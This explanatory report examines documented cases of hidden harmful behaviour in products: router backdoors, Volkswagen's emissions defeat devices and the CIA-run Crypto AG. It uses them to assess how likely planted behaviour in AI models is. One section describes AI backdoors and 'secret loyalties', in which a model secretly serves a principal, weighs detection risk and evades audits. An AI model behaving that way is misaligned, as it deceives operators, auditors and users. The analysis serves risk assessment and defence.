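# How often developers hide harmful behaviour in commercial products, and what that implies for planted behaviour in AI models

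## What counts as hidden harmful behaviour?

Hidden behaviour in a commercial product is something the product does that its maker, or someone working for the maker, knows about and keeps from people entitled to know, whether buyers, regulators or the public. Documented cases involve cars, network equipment and ordinary software. Some researchers fear that somebody could deliberately plant a behaviour in a widely used AI model, and how earlier developers behaved is part of the limited evidence on how likely anyone is to try.

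Cases of hidden harmful behaviour differ widely. The D-Link DIR-605L, a home router, has a built-in login that gives anyone on the local network full control of the device. Securin, a security firm, traces the login to Alpha Networks, the Taiwanese company that manufactured the router for D-Link, and says it was a factory-testing tool that nobody removed before the router went on sale. Volkswagen's diesel cars, by contrast, contained software that detected emissions tests, according to *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The software ran the full pollution controls only during a test and weakened them in normal driving. The cars passed in the laboratory but emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides on the road.

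In both cases the owner had a product with a function he knew nothing about. Most people would still judge the two cases very differently, based on four questions: whether the behaviour was deliberate, whether someone concealed it and from whom, whether it harmed anyone, and whether it depended on a trigger (a condition that switches it on).

Deliberateness has two parts: writing the code on purpose and choosing to leave it in the finished product. Somebody wrote the router's test login on purpose, but nobody seems to have decided to leave it in routers sold for home use. Volkswagen's software was deliberate in both respects, since a routine that recognises an emissions test is of no use until the car is tested.

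Whether a behaviour counts as hidden depends on whose knowledge we consider. The router's owner did not know about the login, and D-Link may not have known either, because a supplier built it in. Volkswagen hid its software from both the regulator and the buyers.

Harm can be actual or only possible. A forgotten login causes no harm until an intruder finds it. Cisco (2014) acknowledged that some of its small-business routers and access points had an "undocumented test interface" that could give an intruder full control, but it knew of no widespread exploitation at the time. The Volkswagen diesel cars polluted on every trip, and many of the people who breathed the exhaust were not Volkswagen customers.

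Both products had a trigger, but the triggers had opposite effects. The router is harmless until someone enters the right password, whereas the cars behaved harmfully by default and switched to good behaviour during the official test. An inspector will therefore never catch the cars' cheating by repeating that test, but she misses the router's hidden login only because she doesn't have the password.

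### From undocumented feature to backdoor

The loosest term in this field is *undocumented feature*, a function that the maker left out of the manual. Its nearest official counterpart is "Hidden Functionality" (*CWE-912*), an entry in the Common Weakness Enumeration, the catalogue of software and hardware weaknesses that the American non-profit MITRE publishes. The entry covers any function that is absent from the documentation and the specification and that users and administrators cannot reach through an obvious interface or command. This includes malicious code, games that programmers hid for fun, and fixed accounts that make support cheaper. MITRE includes the innocent functions because any extra function gives attackers something more to exploit. The definition therefore requires concealment but not malicious intent or harm. MITRE lists the prevalence of hidden functionality as "undetermined".

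A *hard-coded password* is a password that the developer wrote into the software itself. Checkmarx's *Use of Hard-coded Credentials* reproduces the CWE's separate entry for such passwords, which also covers cryptographic keys. Customers often cannot remove a hard-coded password. In 2025, for example, Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre warned that some Cisco telephone software had a fixed login to the "root" account, which has full control of the system. Cisco's developers had meant the login for their own use, and customers could not change or delete it.

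*Defeat device* is a term from emissions law for a design that weakens a vehicle's pollution controls in real driving, even though the vehicle passes its emissions test. The US Clean Air Act prohibits these devices.

The last term, *backdoor*, is the most widely used and the least often defined. It ordinarily means a concealed way into a product. In *Backdoor*, Zdziarski (2016) proposed that a mechanism must meet three tests to qualify: intent, consent and access. Intent and consent correspond fairly closely to the questions about deliberateness and concealment. The access test excludes defeat devices in diesel engines, because they don't let anyone in, so a list of cases that includes cars needs harm as a criterion instead of access.

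The most careful definition is in *Backdoors* (Thomas and Francillon, 2018), which defines a backdoor as an intentional construct, known to the implementer but not to the end user, that undermines the security the user believes the system has. A backdoor needs four components to work: a source of input, such as a network connection; a trigger, which checks the input for the right condition; a payload, the steps that follow once the condition holds; and a privileged state, in which the intruder has powers he should not have.

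To pin down who knows what, Thomas and Francillon describe a system as a finite-state machine: a set of states, plus the conditions that move the system from one state to the next. They then draw up the machine as the developer conceives it, as it actually exists, and as the user expects it to be. (An analyst who takes the product apart produces one more version, which grows more complete as she works.) Suspicious functions sort themselves by the versions in which they appear:

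| Function | In the developer's version | In the actual product | In the user's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary administrator login | yes | yes | yes |
| Intentional backdoor | yes | yes | no |
| Deniable backdoor | outsiders cannot tell | yes | no |
| Accidental vulnerability | no | yes | no |

### Deniability

Thomas and Francillon argue that whether a developer can deny a backdoor depends on how the code gets from trigger to payload. They class every route like a comparison with a fixed password as intentional, because an analyst can find the comparison in the code and nobody writes one by accident. A programming error that lets an intruder seize control is a backdoor if the developer planted it and a vulnerability if the developer made it by mistake, but the code looks the same in both cases.

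Evidence of intent then has to come from elsewhere. If there is a version history, investigators can check who wrote the code and when it was added, as with a failed attempt to plant a backdoor in the Linux kernel in 2003. If only the finished program is available, they can compare successive releases and ask whether the change had a legitimate reason. Thomas and Francillon concede that such reasoning relies on human intuition and gives no concrete proof.

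They applied the scheme to eleven real backdoors, including several in routers and one in a network camera. They found that none was deniable and concluded that the implementers should be held responsible for all of them. This offers only limited reassurance about disguised backdoors, because analysts had already recognised all eleven as backdoors. A planted error that looks like an honest mistake gets patched as a bug and never reaches such a list.

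Sources also differ on what counts as "intentional". One of the eleven is the interface that Cisco described as a leftover from testing, whereas *ROSA* (2025), a paper on the automated search for backdoors, counts a forgotten debug access as an "unintentional" backdoor. They differ mostly in which decision they consider. Thomas and Francillon ask whether somebody wrote the route, while *ROSA* looks at whether somebody meant it to be in the product on sale. The second question matters more for judging developers, but it is much harder to answer from code.

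Even when a maker can't plausibly call a backdoor a coding error, it may still be able to deny that it meant to ship it. CERT/CC, a group at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the disclosure of security flaws, reported in *Tenda firmware (multiple versions) contains hidden authentication backdoor* (2026) that several routers of the Chinese brand Tenda accept a second, undocumented password when the ordinary check fails. Nobody could write a second password check by accident, but Tom's Hardware, in *Hidden backdoor in Tenda routers goes unpatched as company ignores warnings*, found it unclear whether someone had put the login there deliberately or had forgotten to remove a development feature. Tenda replied to CERT/CC on 31 July 2026, confirming the backdoor and announcing patches for all affected models, but it didn't explain why the login existed. The CVE Program, in *CVE-2026-11405*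 (2026), classifies the case under CWE-912, a category that doesn't specify motive.

When a vendor's products repeatedly turn out to contain backdoors, it can be harder to believe that the vendor simply forgot to remove them. Two years before Securin's report on the D-Link router, Taiwan's computer emergency response team listed sixteen other D-Link models with an "undisclosed factory testing backdoor" (TWCERT/CC, *D-Link router*, 2024). But a careless release process explains these repeated findings at least as well as a policy of leaving backdoors in.

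### Who put it there

Deliberate behaviour can come from five sources. It may be company policy, which senior management knows of and approves. A team or a single manager with a target to meet may add it without telling senior management. A lone insider with legitimate access to the product's development may add it without the company's approval. MITRE's example of hidden functionality is a developer who makes a payment program send customers' card numbers to his private e-mail address. A company may also act for a state, because an intelligence service asked, paid or compelled it to. Finally, an outsider may tamper with the product, for instance by breaking into the systems on which the company builds its software.

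An employee who takes a bribe from an outsider still has legitimate access, so they count as an insider. Suppliers are harder to classify. Thomas and Francillon point to device makers that unknowingly shipped third-party software containing a backdoor. Since the supplier is also a developer, such a case should count against the supplier, not the device maker.

Tampering by outsiders should be excluded from any estimate of how often developers hide harmful behaviour. A base rate is the frequency of something in a defined group over a defined time, so a base rate for developers can include only acts by developers and their staff. Outside tampering reflects how skilful attackers are and how badly companies guard their products. Counting it would make the rate rise after a wave of break-ins, even if no developer had behaved any worse. The distinction matters far less to someone inspecting a finished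 product, since a planted function does the same damage whoever wrote it. Often nobody establishes who wrote it, and the author should then be recorded as "unknown".

### What changes with an AI model

Makers of routers and engines write their software line by line, but developers of an AI language model don't write its answers that way. They start with the model as a very large mathematical function whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. During *training*, an automatic procedure feeds the function enormous quantities of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights so that it predicts the text better. Further training makes the kinds of answer the developer wants more likely and other kinds less likely.

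The *system prompt* is a set of standing instructions, separate from the weights, that the developer or a company building a service on the model gives the model before the user's first message. It is written in ordinary language, so a hidden instruction in it is much like a hidden line of code in that anyone who obtains the text can read it.

Nobody can read a model's weights the way an analyst can read a program. The rule that opens a router to a fixed password sits at a definite place in the program. Finding it may take a long time because, as *ROSA* notes, the software inside such devices often comes without source code or development records, but an analyst who has found it can point to it and say what it does. A model's tendency to answer a certain question in a certain way has no such location. It arises from arithmetic across a vast number of weights, most of which also contribute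 to countless unrelated answers. Researchers can partly read what goes on inside a model, but they can't extract a list of everything it would do. People learn a model's behaviour mostly by trying it out, which doesn't reveal what the model does in response to a trigger nobody tries.

Thomas and Francillon could call eleven backdoors intentional because the code contained an explicit route. A model's weights contain no such route, so a planted behaviour (one that somebody put there on purpose) can look exactly like a side effect of training. Under their scheme, nearly every backdoor in a model's weights would therefore be deniable. Proof of intent would have to come from the training data, records of who changed what, or people willing to disclose it.

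In an AI model, a *backdoor* is a concealed behaviour that a particular condition switches on. A simple backdoor pairs one trigger with one response. For example, the model might insert a certain flaw into the program it is writing when a certain phrase appears. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, by Kwon and colleagues, uses the term *secret loyalty* for a more ambitious design, in which someone has intentionally caused a model to advance the interests of a specific actor, the *principal*, without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. The principal could be a hostile state, an executive at the AI company or another powerful actor.

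Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* summarises two scales on which Kwon and colleagues place such models. The first is how broad the trigger is, from a narrow condition defined by the attacker to the model continuously assessing every situation. The second is how freely the model can act, from giving a single response fixed in advance to doing whatever it judges useful to the principal. A simple backdoor has a narrow trigger and a fixed response. The scales are independent, so a model might wait for a password and then use its own judgement, or watch every conversation for an opening and always take the same small action.

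At the broad end of both scales, the attacker supplies only a goal and the model has to work out how to pursue it, which no router or engine controller has had to do. According to *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, the model must represent who the principal is and what the principal wants, recognise an opportunity, weigh the risk of detection and choose a suitable action.

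Writers disagree on whether the developer can be a party to the secret. Another LessWrong essay, *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, includes the AI developer among those the loyalty is hidden from, so a loyalty that the company installed as a matter of policy would not count. The wider definition of Kwon and colleagues is better suited to a comparison with commercial products, which has to consider whether harmful behaviour was company policy. Under either definition, intent is the hardest thing to establish. Kwon and colleagues mention a deployed model, one of the most capable of its time, that consulted a particular individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This would be a secret loyalty only if someone had intended it, which the behaviour alone cannot show.

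### Disclosed on paper, invisible in use

Some behaviours are disclosed publicly but hidden from users when they occur. For example, an AI developer might state in a system card, the document that describes a model's tests, limits and safeguards at release, that the model deliberately gives weaker help on certain subjects and does not tell the user when it does so.

Disclosure of this kind is valuable because journalists, regulators and competitors can read the document and object. Kwon and colleagues rely on this when they distinguish secret loyalties from overt ones, such as directives in a model spec, a document in which a developer sets out how its model should behave. They argue that governance, market pressure and public scrutiny can possibly deal with overt loyalties, while secret loyalties are designed to evade such oversight. Disclosure helps users much less, because they would have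 to know about the document, and even then they could not tell whether a particular answer had been weakened.

Here the behaviour is visible to the regulator but, in practice, hidden from the user. Such cases are best counted separately. Counting them with engine software used to cheat a government test would overstate the record of concealment, and leaving them out would let any maker avoid being counted by disclosing the behaviour in one sentence deep in a long document.

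## How did engine software cheat emissions tests?

Volkswagen's diesel cars are probably the best documented case of hidden behaviour in a commercial product, because the company pleaded guilty and agreed to a detailed written account of what its employees had done. The account is a statement of facts attached to the US Justice Department's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement* with Volkswagen, which both sides signed in January 2017. It covers only the United States and refers to managers as "Supervisor A" to "Supervisor F" instead of naming them. But Volkswagen accepted every fact in it as true and promised not to contradict it in later proceedings, and few other engine makers have conceded anything comparable.

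### Why the engineers could not meet the limit

Diesel engines burn fuel at high temperatures with excess air, which causes nitrogen and oxygen from the air to combine into nitrogen oxides (NOx). These gases irritate the lungs and contribute to smog. Engineers can reduce NOx by feeding some of the exhaust back into the cylinders, which cools the combustion, or by treating the exhaust afterwards, for instance with a solution of urea. The drawbacks are more soot, more wear, higher fuel consumption or an extra tank to refill.

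The United States phased in a much stricter NOx limit from 2004, and every new car had to meet it by model year 2007. The limit, 0.07 grams per mile, was about a quarter of what Europe's Euro 5 standard allowed diesel cars from 2009. Volkswagen was designing a new 2.0-litre diesel engine for the American market. By 2006, according to the statement of facts, the managers responsible had realised that they could not design a diesel that met the limit and still attracted enough American customers.

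The trade-off is easier to see in the larger 3.0-litre engine, which Volkswagen's subsidiary Audi developed. Audi's engineers could have injected more urea solution into the exhaust, but the cars would have needed a bigger tank for it, which would have taken up boot space, or more frequent visits to the garage. Instead, they programmed the engine to inject less on the road than in the test.

American law fairly clearly prohibited software that cheated emissions tests. A manufacturer had to obtain a certificate from the EPA before selling a car, and its application had to describe and justify every function that adjusted the pollution controls in response to temperature, speed or a similar signal. A function could weaken the controls in normal driving only if an exception applied, such as protecting the vehicle from damage. Volkswagen's employees described the engine's technology to the regulators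 in detail but left out the function that made it pass the emissions test.

### How the software told a test from a journey

Regulators tested cars on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets a car drive in place. The car followed a published sequence of speeds, so software could recognise it. The EPA's notice of violation listed the signals Volkswagen's software used: the position of the steering wheel, the speed of the car, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. Volkswagen's engineers borrowed the idea of separate test and road modes from Audi.

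The people involved knew what they were building. In May 2006, a Volkswagen engineer warned colleagues by e-mail that Audi's function, called an "acoustic function", served only to beat the emissions test and that they could not use it in that form for the American project. Other engineers objected that autumn and raised the matter with Supervisor B. At a meeting in November, he decided to go ahead and told the attendees, in effect, not to get caught.

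In 2012, parts began to fail in Volkswagen's cars on American roads. Engineers suspected that the cars were staying in test mode during ordinary driving, which stressed the exhaust system more than it could bear for long. If they were right, the cars could meet the emissions limit, but not for as long as a customer would expect the hardware to last. When the engineers explained the problem to Supervisors A and E, using a document that illustrated the software, each told them to destroy it.

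The engineers then made the deception more precise by reprogramming the cars to start in road mode and leave it only when they recognised a test. They also added a check on the steering wheel, which drivers don't turn during a dynamometer test. Some employees objected again, but Supervisor A approved the change in April 2013. Volkswagen put the new software into new cars and, during maintenance, into cars that customers already owned. Its employees told regulators and customers that the update, released around 2014, was an improvement.

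According to the statement of facts, the cars emitted up to 35 times the US limit for NOx on the road, slightly below the EPA's figure. Volkswagen sold about 585,000 of the cars in the United States, including Audi and Porsche models. Automotive Fleet's *VW, Audi Diesels Circumvented Clean-Air Regs* (2015) reported that the EPA's first notice covered only the four-cylinder cars, about 482,000 of them. Volkswagen said around 11 million vehicles were affected worldwide.

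### How the cheating came to light

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research organisation, started the work that exposed the cheating, though it was not looking for fraud. It knew from road tests in Europe that diesel cars there emitted far more than their laboratory results suggested, and it commissioned West Virginia University to find out whether diesels built for the stricter American limit did better.

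The university's engineers tested three cars, a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5, with portable measuring equipment on board. In their May 2014 report, the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the NOx limit and the Passat 5 to 20 times, depending on the route. The BMW mostly stayed at or below the limit. Both Volkswagens had passed dynamometer tests in the laboratory of the California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's emissions regulator.

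An unusual route or a single faulty part was unlikely to explain the gap between laboratory and road emissions, although only three cars were tested. The BMW had done well on such routes, and the two Volkswagens cleaned their exhaust in different ways. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* notes that the excess emissions appeared both in older models, which trapped NOx in a catalyst, and in newer ones, which used urea.

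CARB and the EPA asked Volkswagen increasingly specific questions about the discrepancy, and its engineers formed a task force to answer them. In April 2014 the task force briefed Supervisor E on the fines Volkswagen might face for each car if the regulators found the defeat device. He and other supervisors decided to keep the device secret while appearing to cooperate. On 1 October 2014 Volkswagen employees gave CARB false reasons for the discrepancy, including driving patterns and technical issues.

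That December Volkswagen recalled the cars for a software change that was supposed to solve the problem. CARB tested the recalled cars in the laboratory and on the road, and in July 2015 told Volkswagen that NOx was still too high. The regulators also threatened not to certify the 2016 models, which would have stopped Volkswagen from selling them.

On 18 August 2015 Supervisors A and D approved a script that continued the concealment at the next day's meeting with CARB, the Californian regulator. At the meeting a Volkswagen employee disobeyed his instructions and explained that some cars treated their emissions differently on a dynamometer than on the road. On 3 September Supervisor D formally admitted to the defeat device but gave the false impression that he had only just learned of it. The EPA announced its notice of violation on 18 September in a joint release with CARB, *EPA, California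 Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*.

Audi took longer to admit cheating with the 3.0-litre engine. In January 2015, CARB refused to certify the 2016 models until Audi confirmed that they did not share the problem. Audi employees falsely assured CARB of this on 24 March, and CARB approved the cars the next day. When the EPA issued a second notice on 2 November, Volkswagen publicly denied installing any forbidden software in these engines. Audi's representatives admitted to the EPA on 19 November that the engines had a defeat device.

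About 40 employees of Volkswagen and Audi deleted thousands of documents. Several took a company lawyer's remarks as a hint to do so before an order to preserve records took effect. Volkswagen later recovered many of the files. Without them, much less of this history might be public.

### Guilty pleas and trials

Volkswagen pleaded guilty on 10 March 2017 to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing goods using false statements (Justice Department, *Volkswagen AG Sentenced in Connection with Conspiracy to Cheat U.S. Emissions Tests*). It paid a $2.8 billion criminal fine and $1.5 billion in civil penalties, on top of roughly $11 billion for customers and an environmental fund. When the plea deal became public, US prosecutors also announced charges against six executives and employees (Justice Department, *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*).

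German courts are still deciding who was personally responsible. In 2025, after a trial of almost four years, the regional court in Braunschweig found four former Volkswagen managers guilty of fraud. It sentenced two of them to prison and gave the other two suspended sentences, but an appeal is pending. The last large trial opened there on 24 November 2026, according to the Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Abschließender VW-Dieselprozess in Braunschweig begonnen*. Prosecutors accuse six former managers and employees of, among other things, knowing about the illegal device and failing to stop the production and sale of the cars, more than nine million by the prosecutors' count. The court has scheduled more than 150 hearing days, up to December 2028.

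### Earlier and later cases

Volkswagen had settled a similar accusation four decades before. US authorities have also pursued many other engine makers, and the penalties have grown enormously.

| Maker and year of settlement | Vehicles or engines | Penalty | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen, 1974 | about 25,000 cars of model year 1973 | $120,000 | not admitted |
| General Motors, 1995 | about 470,000 Cadillacs | $11 million, within a $45 million settlement | denied |
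| Caterpillar, Cummins, Detroit Diesel, Mack, Navistar, Renault and Volvo, 1998 | about 1.3 million heavy-duty diesel engines | $83.4 million, within a settlement worth about $1 billion | denied |
| Fiat Chrysler, 2019 and 2022 | just over 100,000 Ram pickups and Jeeps | $305 million civil; about $300 million criminal | denied in 2019, admitted in 2022 |
| Daimler, 2020 | about 250,000 Mercedes cars and vans | $875 million | denied |
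| Cummins, 2024 | about 630,000 Ram pickup engines with defeat devices, 330,000 more with undisclosed functions | $1.675 billion | denied |
| Hino, 2025 | more than 105,000 engines | $522 million criminal fine, within a $1.6 billion settlement | admitted |

In the oldest cases, the engines did not need to recognise a test. Volkswagen's 1973 cars had temperature-sensitive switches that turned off part of the pollution controls in cool weather, and the EPA objected that the company had not disclosed them. The Cadillacs tended to stall when the heating or air conditioning was on, so General Motors programmed the engines to take in more fuel at those times. This raised carbon monoxide emissions to as much as three times the limit, but the official test ran with the air conditioning off. The truck engines switched to a fuel-saving mode when a truck held a steady speed on a highway, which the test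 barely covered.

A manufacturer that exploits a gap in a test can argue that it followed the rules as written, and General Motors treated its case as a dispute over how to read the regulations. That defence is far weaker when the software checks whether a test is under way. The harm to people breathing the exhaust may be the same in both cases, but only detecting the test is strong evidence that the manufacturer intended to deceive the tester.

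Engineers at Hino, a Japanese truck maker owned by Toyota, altered emissions data and sometimes made up results without running a test. The company also failed to disclose some software functions, but most of the fraud was false paperwork, so we can learn little from it about how often makers hide behaviour in the product itself.

The last column of the table needs careful reading. Volkswagen in 2017, Fiat Chrysler's American subsidiary in 2022 and Hino in 2025 admitted intent when they pleaded guilty to crimes, but companies that settle civil claims normally admit nothing, whatever they did. Fiat Chrysler denied in 2019 that it had set out to cheat, then its subsidiary pleaded guilty in 2022 to conspiracy over the same vehicles. That denial was unreliable, and other companies' denials may be too. However, a large settlement does not prove intent. Cummins said it had seen no evidence that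 anyone acted in bad faith, and no court has tested that statement. German prosecutors fined Daimler €870 million in 2019 for negligent supervision, which is not a finding that its management planned a fraud.

### Searching the software itself

All these cases depended on regulators, or researchers whose work prompted them, examining particular vehicles. In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li, Pawlowski and colleagues (2017) instead collected about 900 versions of engine-controller software and searched them automatically for code that recognises a test. They found a potential defeat device in more than 400 versions, which spanned eight years. Nearly all belonged to the Volkswagen group. The researchers also described a simpler device in the Fiat 500X that weakened the pollution controls once the engine had run for longer than an official test lasts.

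The share of more than two-fifths does not estimate how common cheating was, because the sample was mainly Volkswagen software, a single model could contribute many versions, and the search was designed around devices the researchers already knew about. Code that could recognise a test also may not have been active in every car. But the researchers showed that outsiders without the source code can find this kind of hidden behaviour on a large scale once they know what it looks like.

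Both manufacturers bought their engine controllers from the German supplier Bosch. Technical documents with Bosch's name on them described the function that Volkswagen used, and the researchers inferred that Bosch had written the code and that the carmakers had chosen the settings that made it work as a defeat device. In 2019, Bosch accepted a €90 million fine from German prosecutors for negligent supervision. Employees of another supplier, identified only as "Company A" in the statement of facts, also worked on Volkswagen's software. Volkswagen owned half of that firm and was its largest customer.

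Dividing the work this way makes responsibility hard to assign. A supplier can provide a function with a legitimate use, such as making a cold engine quieter, and leave the carmaker to decide when it switches on. Each company then has part of the knowledge and can blame the other. Anyone counting developers who hid harmful behaviour has to decide whether such a case involves one or two.

### Does protecting the engine justify higher emissions?

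The largest remaining dispute is over software that manufacturers can use without hiding it. Returning exhaust to the cylinders can leave deposits in the engine, especially in cold weather, so many manufacturers programmed their diesels to do it fully only within a range of outside temperatures. Engineers call this range a *thermal window*. Outside it, the car emits more NOx. Auto Express describes thermal windows as software that protects the engine by preventing a build-up, and the manufacturers see them the same way. Critics point out that official tests took place at room temperature, well inside the window, while much of Europe is colder for much of the year.

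EU law bans defeat devices but makes an exception where one is needed to protect the engine from damage and keep the vehicle safe. The EU Court of Justice has read this exception narrowly. In December 2020, in a French case about an unnamed carmaker, it held that the exception covers only sudden and immediate damage, not gradual clogging and ageing. In July 2022 it ruled on Volkswagen cars whose software kept emissions controls fully working only when the outside temperature was between 15 and 33 degrees Celsius. It held that such software is a defeat device, and that a manufacturer may use it only to prevent an immediate risk of engine damage serious enough to make driving dangerous. Even then, the device is unlawful if it would have to operate for most of the year.

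The court later ruled, in March 2023, that buyers can claim compensation from a manufacturer that was merely negligent, and in August 2025 that a manufacturer cannot escape liability just because the authorities had approved the vehicle type. A car can therefore contain a defeat device under EU law even if its maker did not intend to deceive anyone. Until 2016, European carmakers did not have to describe functions such as thermal windows when they applied for approval, so a regulator's ignorance of one is weak evidence that the carmaker was hiding it.

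England's High Court took a different view on 10 July 2026, when it decided the main legal questions in a case that about 1.6 million people had brought against many carmakers. The judge, Lady Justice Cockerill, examined 20 sample vehicles from Mercedes-Benz, Ford, Nissan, Renault and Peugeot-Citroën. Volkswagen had settled earlier English claims in 2022. According to the official summary, the High Court's *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026), a defeat device must sense some feature of the test and have the purpose of making the pollution controls work better during it, so higher emissions outside the test are not enough.

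The two courts take a similar view of engine protection, since Cockerill would also accept only an immediate risk of damage that makes driving hazardous. But they disagree about what a manufacturer has to justify. Under the English definition, manufacturers don't have to show that most thermal windows protect the engine. Leigh Day (2026), one of the claimants' law firms, called this a significant divergence from much of Europe.

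Three of the 20 vehicles failed even the English test. One was a Mercedes with a function that adjusted engine cooling. Constable (2026) summarises why Cockerill ruled against it in a later judgment in the same litigation, *Various Claimants v Mercedes-Benz Group AG and Others*. The function worked at the temperatures and pressures of the official test, on a timer that ran slightly longer than the test, and Mercedes's own expert could not credibly explain it. Mercedes had removed it in a software update in December 2015, three months after the Volkswagen scandal broke.

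The other two were Peugeot-Citroën models that injected fuel in two stages under certain conditions. Cockerill accepted that the main purpose of this function was to reduce noise and soot. But the conditions for switching it on matched the most demanding part of the test, and in road tests it operated for only one second. She concluded that it, too, detected the test. She did not have a confession like Volkswagen's in either case. She inferred the purpose from how closely the design fitted the test, as investigators must when a maker denies intent.

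Cockerill also recorded what she would have decided under a broader definition of a defeat device, closer to the EU's. By Constable's count, 12 of the 32 functions that the claimants had challenged in Mercedes, Peugeot-Citroën, Renault and Nissan cars would then have qualified. The claimants calculate that the number of sample vehicles with at least one defeat device would have risen from three to 12, out of 20. The broader definition therefore makes cheating appear four times as common in the same cars. The narrow English count is the better guide to how often developers deliberately deceive, although it may miss manufacturers that knew how their thermal windows affected emissions.

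The litigation continues. Constable postponed the compensation trial for every manufacturer except Mercedes. On 8 October 2026 Cockerill refused the claimants permission to appeal, so they have to ask the Court of Appeal directly (Claims Journal, *UK Court Refuses Permission to Appeal in Diesel Emissions Suits Against Carmakers*, 2026). Mercedes has since argued in court that it owes its customers nothing because they suffered no loss (Law360, *Mercedes Says It Owes Dieselgate Customers Nothing*).

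## What has been hidden in network and encryption equipment?

Hidden weaknesses in network and encryption equipment have often benefited a government, sometimes without the maker's knowledge, whereas carmakers cheated emissions tests for their own commercial benefit. The evidence also varies more in strength. An internal CIA history describes how the agency secretly ran a Swiss manufacturer of cipher machines, while a recent accusation against Chinese solar equipment depends largely on two unnamed people.

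Encryption scrambles a message with a secret key, a string of binary digits (bits). Someone without the key can try every possible key, but each extra bit doubles the work. In 1996, researchers broke 40-bit encryption in 30 hours on ordinary computers. Longer keys soon made this method impractical, so an eavesdropper is better off having the system weakened before anyone uses it.

Schneier, Fredrikson and colleagues (2015), in *Surreptitiously Weakening Cryptographic Systems*, compared five weaknesses from the point of view of a saboteur, meaning whoever put the weakness there. They included probable accidents, because a saboteur could imitate them. Of the ten properties they rated, four matter most here:

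| Weakness | Hard to detect | Few people need to know | Can pass as a mistake | Others cannot use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lotus Notes, export version | low | low | low | high |
| Dual_EC random number generator | medium | low | low | high |
| Debian random number generator | high | high | high | low |
| Heartbleed | high | high | high | low |
| Apple's duplicated "goto" line | high | high | high | low |

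The last three were probably honest mistakes. In one, a developer of Debian, a version of Linux, removed two lines of code that a debugging tool had flagged. For two years, affected computers chose their keys from only 32,767 possibilities, so anyone who noticed could try them all.

The ratings are subjective, but they suggest a trade-off between keeping a weakness exclusive and making it look accidental. A saboteur who wants to be the only one able to exploit a weakness has to build a secret into the design, which takes more people and is hard to pass off as a mistake. A missing or duplicated line of code needs only one engineer and looks like carelessness, but it exposes the victims to everybody. An intelligence agency that wants to read foreign messages without helping its rivals therefore has reason to choose an exclusive weakness, even though it leaves more evidence of intent.

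### Crypto AG

The best-documented case of equipment weakened for a state involves Crypto AG, a Swiss company that the Swedish engineer Boris Hagelin founded in 1952. Hagelin had made a fortune during the Second World War by licensing a cipher machine to the US Army. His friend William Friedman became chief cryptologist of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency that intercepts and deciphers foreign communications.

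According to Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*, William Friedman and Boris Hagelin made an unwritten agreement in the 1950s that Hagelin would keep his most secure machines from certain countries. The CIA made this a contract in 1960, paying him $600,000 for lost sales and $75,000 a year as a consultant. The intelligence agencies also agreed to rewrite the instruction manuals to give different customers different advice on using the machines securely. From 1965 the NSA designed ciphers for Crypto AG that looked strong but that it could break.

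In June 1970 the German foreign intelligence service, the BND, bought the Swiss encryption company Crypto AG for 25 million Swiss francs (about $7 million) and passed half the shares to the CIA. Trustees and a Liechtenstein law firm hid the real owners. Siemens provided technical advice and agreed to pose as the owner if anyone asked. The two agencies set the company's policy at secret meetings.

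Most of the machines had ciphers that were weaker than they looked, rather than a secret entrance. Someone who knew the flaw and had enough computing power could read the messages. Crypto AG made strong and weak versions. At first, NATO members, Sweden and Switzerland could buy the strong ones, but the NSA gradually had Spain, Greece, Italy, Turkey and others moved to the weak ones. The BND objected to selling weak machines to its allies.

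At its height, Crypto AG was the preferred supplier for 80 to 90 per cent of the world market. The targets included Iran, Iraq, Egypt, Libya, Argentina, Indonesia and the Vatican. In 1977 the NSA was reading about 57 per cent of the enciphered messages it intercepted, and would have read an estimated 29 per cent or less without Crypto AG. In 1988 the Americans decrypted 19,000 Iranian messages. These figures come from the agencies' own accounts of a success, so they may overstate it.

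Governments bought the machines, but other people were affected too. The National Security Archive's *Operation Condor Countries Used Crypto AG Devices* (2020) reports that South American dictatorships used the machines in Operation Condor, their joint campaign of repression against political opponents. This raises the question of how much US officials knew about atrocities as they happened.

Crypto AG's engineers became suspicious early, because managers kept replacing their designs with weaker ones from outside. Peter Frutiger, the head of research and development, gave Syria a secure version of a voice encryption device that the BND's cipher specialists had weakened. The chief executive dismissed him in March 1977, although the NSA and the CIA thought a disgruntled former employee would be more dangerous. (Frutiger said in 2020 that he had known about the operation, had cooperated with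 it and had left for reasons of conscience.)

The Swiss federal police had an accurate account of the scheme that same year, according to *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), an inquiry by GPDel, the Swiss parliament's committee for overseeing the intelligence services. The company's former research chief told the police that German and American intelligence owned the firm and had it build weaknesses into machines for export. The police turned to the army's signals office, which needed an exported machine to examine and did not get one until 1982. A year later, even though its specialists had the machine and knew what to look for, the office concluded that it could neither prove nor rule out manipulation. The specialists did find that the circuits did not quite match the user documentation.

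Customers also found weaknesses, but the company reassured them. When Argentina's navy discovered one in 1979, the chief executive offered a repair that the NSA had designed. After the Falklands War of 1982, Argentina learned that the Americans and British had broken its communications, and it complained again. Kjell-Ove Widman, a Swedish mathematician whom the agencies had placed in the company, blamed old voice scramblers and insisted that the digital machines were secure, and Argentina kept buying them.

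The secret came closest to being exposed after March 1992, when Iran arrested Crypto AG salesman Hans Bühler on charges that included spying. He spent nine months in prison. The BND secretly paid $1 million to bring him home, Crypto AG dismissed him, and he told journalists that the machines had backdoors. The police questioned him and 20 other people connected with the company in 1994, but only two could describe any manipulation. GPDel found that the police closed the matter in 1995 without learning who owned Crypto AG.

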